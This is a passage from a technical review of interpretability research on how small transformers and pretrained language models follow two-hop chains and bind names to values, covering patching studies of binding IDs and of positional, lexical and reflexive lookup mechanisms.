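*A Implies B* calls the pretrained models' reasoning "lazy" because the circuit does little until the query appears. The three-layer model, in contrast, has a partial answer by its second layer. This difference surprised the researchers, who had expected pretrained models to behave like the small one.

This comparison confuses layers with positions. The probe found the partial answer in the vector at the marker, which comes after the query, so the partial answer is early in the network but not necessarily early in the prompt. The small model also seems to wait for the query before solving the linear chain, since probes from the query onward found no answer for that chain when the query was about the operator chain.

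Size doesn't explain the difference either, since other small models also differ in when they follow the chain. The three-layer two-hop model starts following it only at the query, while the 12-layer variable-binding model moves the number along the chain before the query appears.

Other explanations are possible. Most of the three-layer model's training problems asked about the operator chain, so preparing for that question would usually be useful. The pretrained models were given a few examples with both kinds of question. The small model also has to solve a longer problem with only three layers, so it must start early, whereas Gemma-2-9B can do the work later, in layers 19 to 30.

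The layout of the prompt probably matters as well. When Chen and colleagues put the facts first, patching the middle-layer activations at the last token of the expression strongly affected the answer. That token comes before the question, "C is", so these pretrained models had already combined the expression with the facts, or at least retrieved the truth values, by then. Waiting for the question would have saved little computation because there was only one expression to ask about. In *A Implies B*, the question concerns only one of two rules, so half the work of evaluating both in advance would be unnecessary.

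*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) provides some evidence, from a different task, of waiting until the question comes. In its prompts, two objects each have one colour in reality and another in a painting. A probe at an object's token identified that object's colours only slightly better than the other object's, by 0.07 in a Qwen model and 0.09 in a Pythia model. The advantage disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler. The study concludes that the models read the colour from its source again when the question comes, rather than keeping it in a lasting slot.

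Researchers could separate these explanations by training small models on prompts with one or several possible questions, varying how often each question occurs, and fine-tuning a pretrained model on the same data. If laziness depends on size, the small models should prepare answers in every condition.

### Two-hop chains with distractors

For chains, small and pretrained models have been compared only by their answers. Guo and colleagues gave Llama2-7B prompts stating that one person is the father of a second, and the second the father of a third, then had it complete a sentence about whose grandfather the first person is. Other templates were about places, languages, species and time zones. With one chain, the model could name the third person. Adding a second chain cut the probability of the right answer by about half on every topic, and the model gave the ends of the two chains nearly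 equal probabilities.

OLMo-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B behaved similarly with one distractor chain. With more than one, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 favoured the right answer, while OLMo gave it a lower probability than the wrong ones.

This resembles the three-layer model at step 400, before its jump in accuracy. Guo and colleagues therefore predicted that a little training would produce the same jump in Llama2-7B. After they fine-tuned it on 1,000 prompts with one distractor chain each, it gave the right answer a high probability even on prompts with four distractor chains.

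The result rules out a method that only works for two chains, such as one that depends on their exact positions. But any method that follows the chain from the query should handle extra distractors, whether it takes one hop per layer or uses doubling. Guo and colleagues didn't patch or ablate heads in Llama2-7B, so they haven't shown that it had the guessing circuit before fine-tuning or the sequential query afterwards.

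It is also unclear whether fine-tuning taught the model a new method or made it use one it already had. The two-hop prompts contained no solved examples. In *A Implies B*, Mistral-7B was given six and answered 96% of the questions about the simple rule correctly despite the rival rule. That task is different, but the result is a reason to repeat the two-hop test with examples in the prompt before concluding that a pretrained model can only guess.

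### Early evidence on binding

Pretrained models must also track which value belongs to which name. In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) searched the 1,640 heads and MLPs of LLaMA-13B for a small set that fetches the value of a variable x for use in a sum or difference. Patching in the set's activations from a prompt with a different value of x had to change the answer accordingly, and patching them in from a prompt with a different operation had to leave the answer unchanged.

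The search found nine heads, all in layers 11 to 19, and one MLP. On new problems, patching these ten components had the intended effect 84% of the time for the first requirement and 82% for the second. Patching them also worked for multiplication, which the search hadn't used.

Without the second requirement, the search chose ten MLPs, mostly in late layers, and patching from a prompt with a different operation left the answer unchanged only 11% of the time. Davies and colleagues suggest that these MLPs write the result of the arithmetic. If so, attention heads fetch the numbers and MLPs combine them in LLaMA-13B, as in the small model of Exoo and colleagues.

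The experiment doesn't show how the heads know which value belongs to x. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models give both members of a pair the same internal tag, or binding ID. If a prompt places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, Alice and France would share one tag, and Bob and Thailand another. A question about Bob then leads to the country with Bob's tag. Written as vectors, the representations of an entity e and an attribute a in pair k are

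$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k),$$

where f represents the content and b the tag.

Their first test replaced the activations at "France" with those at the first country in a different prompt. When asked about Alice, LLaMA-30B gave the capital of the new country. This is evidence against the kind of address found in small models, where the position of a country holds the name of the person who lives there. If LLaMA-30B used that kind of address, the new activations would have contained a different name, and a search for Alice should have failed.

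The researchers then swapped only the tags. They estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over many prompts, then added it to the model's representation of one country and subtracted it from that of the other. Accuracy fell from about 99% to between 0% and 3%, because the model now matched each person with the wrong country. Swapping the people's tags instead had the same effect. Swapping both brought accuracy back to at least 97%, since the pairs matched again. Using random vectors in place of the tag differences had almost no effect.

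Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model they tested. They also report that a model used a different mechanism on one question-answering task. Their main tests had only two pairs per prompt.

### Three ways to find the right pair

Later studies found that the tag mostly represents order. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises the usual account, in which the model represents Bob as belonging to the second pair and then retrieves the second country. This order is different from the token's position in the prompt. Feng and Steinhardt changed the position codes of the activations with little effect on the answers, so the tag seems to be part of the vector once the model has assigned it.

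Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, showed that order isn't enough for longer lists. They designed pairs of prompts in which each possible mechanism leads to a different answer:

| Prompt | Pairs, in order | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann–ale, Joe–jam, Pete–pie, Tim–tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
| Counterfactual | Joe–ale, Ann–pie, Pete–jam, Tim–tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

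They ran the original prompt but, just before the model retrieves the answer, replaced the last token's residual stream with the one from the counterfactual. If the vector means "second pair", the answer should be jam. If it means "the pair that contains Ann", the answer should be ale. If it is a pointer to the word "pie", the answer should be pie. They call these mechanisms positional, lexical and reflexive, respectively.

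Causal masking creates a need for the reflexive mechanism because it prevents a position from receiving information from later ones. In "Tim loves tea", the position of "tea" can hold a record of Tim, so a model can find "tea" by searching for Tim. But the position of "Tim" can't hold a record of "tea", so the model needs another method to answer "Who loves tea?"

In the third result, the patched vector contained a pointer to the answer, "pie", rather than the answer itself. The researchers tested this with a counterfactual whose answer, "cod", didn't appear in the original prompt. The model did not answer "cod" after the patch, because the pointer had nothing to point to in that prompt. It did answer "cod" when they patched one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer.

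With 20 groups in the prompt, Gemma-2-2B relied almost entirely on order for the first and last groups. In the middle, order accounted for only about 20% of its answers, and many errors fell on groups close to the right one. The model relied on the lexical and reflexive mechanisms there. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the score of group i as

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\},$$

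where i<sub>P</sub>, i<sub>L</sub> and i<sub>R</sub> are the groups that the three mechanisms select. The first term is a bell curve around i<sub>P</sub>, and its width σ depends on the place in the list. The other two terms each add to the score of exactly one group.

This formula predicted the model's answer probabilities with an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Always predicting the group i<sub>P</sub> scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for giving every group the same probability. For questions about the last item in a group of three, leaving out the lexical term lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.75, while leaving out the reflexive term lowered it only to 0.92. For questions about the first item, the reflexive term mattered more, as expected from the masking argument. The researchers averaged over 150 patches for each combination of groups, so the formula may be less accurate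 for a single prompt.

The same mixture appeared in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Adding filler text weakened the lexical mechanism and made the positional one less precise. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this could explain why models often miss information in the middle of a long prompt.

### The small-model address in larger models

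The lexical mechanism corresponds to the address in the small models. In q=b, the small variable-binding model stores the name q at the position of b and later finds the value by matching q. Pretrained models also appear to match names this way, but they combine it with order and pointers. The small model doesn't rely only on names either, since its line-1 shortcut seems to work without matching names.

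A small model can also rely almost entirely on order. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer on prompts that list coloured shapes, assign an item to each shape, and ask which item goes with a colour. It answered perfectly with up to eight shapes, the most it had seen in training, but averaged 37.2% accuracy on longer lists. Patching showed that it matched positions in the list. Probes found little information about a shape's colour at the shape's own token, so the model had not stored the address there.

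The researchers then trained the model on images of the same shapes, and after that on a mixture of images and text. A shape can appear anywhere in an image, so its place in the sequence no longer helped. The model switched to matching content, and its accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5%, although it had still never trained on more than eight shapes. These versions copy the colour to the shape's token, much as the small variable-binding model copies a name to the value beside it. The training data therefore strongly influences which kind of lookup a model learns, even when its size and architecture stay the same.

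The mechanisms that models rely on also vary with architecture. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) applied the tests of Gur-Arieh and colleagues to 22 pretrained models. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) makes attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. Thirteen of the models use it in the same way in every layer, while the other nine vary it between layers or leave it out of some. The positional mechanism had the largest share of the three mechanisms in all thirteen models with uniform RoPE and in none of the other nine. Its share ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5-72B to 22% in the smallest Gemma-4 model.

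These models also differ in their training data, so Enouen and Galhotra examined three versions of a 665-million-parameter model trained with the same settings. The table shows how often each mechanism determined the answer after training on texts of up to 16,000 tokens.

| Version | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE and full attention in every layer | 17.6% | 56.6% | 1.6% |
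| RoPE everywhere, half the layers see only nearby tokens | 19.4% | 46.6% | 2.1% |
| The same, but RoPE only in the layers that see nearby tokens | 10.0% | 68.6% | 1.4% |

Removing position encoding from some layers made the model rely more on content, and the same happened after further training on longer texts. Limiting how far the other layers can attend did not have this effect. The comparison covers one task and one training run per version. It also shows that a model with RoPE in every layer can rely mainly on names, so the result for the 22 models isn't a general rule about RoPE.

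The third version, which matches by content, was better at finding several relevant items in a long text and answering questions about the text, but worse at telling similar names apart.

The exact shares depend on how researchers measure them. Enouen and Galhotra found that order had the largest share in Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Buzeta and colleagues tested text-only models from the same families and found that content had 1.2 times as much influence as order in Qwen2.5 and 1.8 times as much in Qwen3. The two studies used different tasks and chose the layer to patch differently, so comparisons within each study are more reliable. For example, Buzeta and colleagues found that the versions of Qwen trained on images rely more on content than the text-only versions do.

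To compare two entities, a model may need to handle both at one token, and neither names nor order tags explain how it does so. *Slot Machines* (2026) found that single tokens contain information about several entities, but the models it examined struggled with a task that seems to require several bindings at one token. Newer frontier models can do the task, which suggests they have a better way of binding than the models whose circuits researchers have examined.
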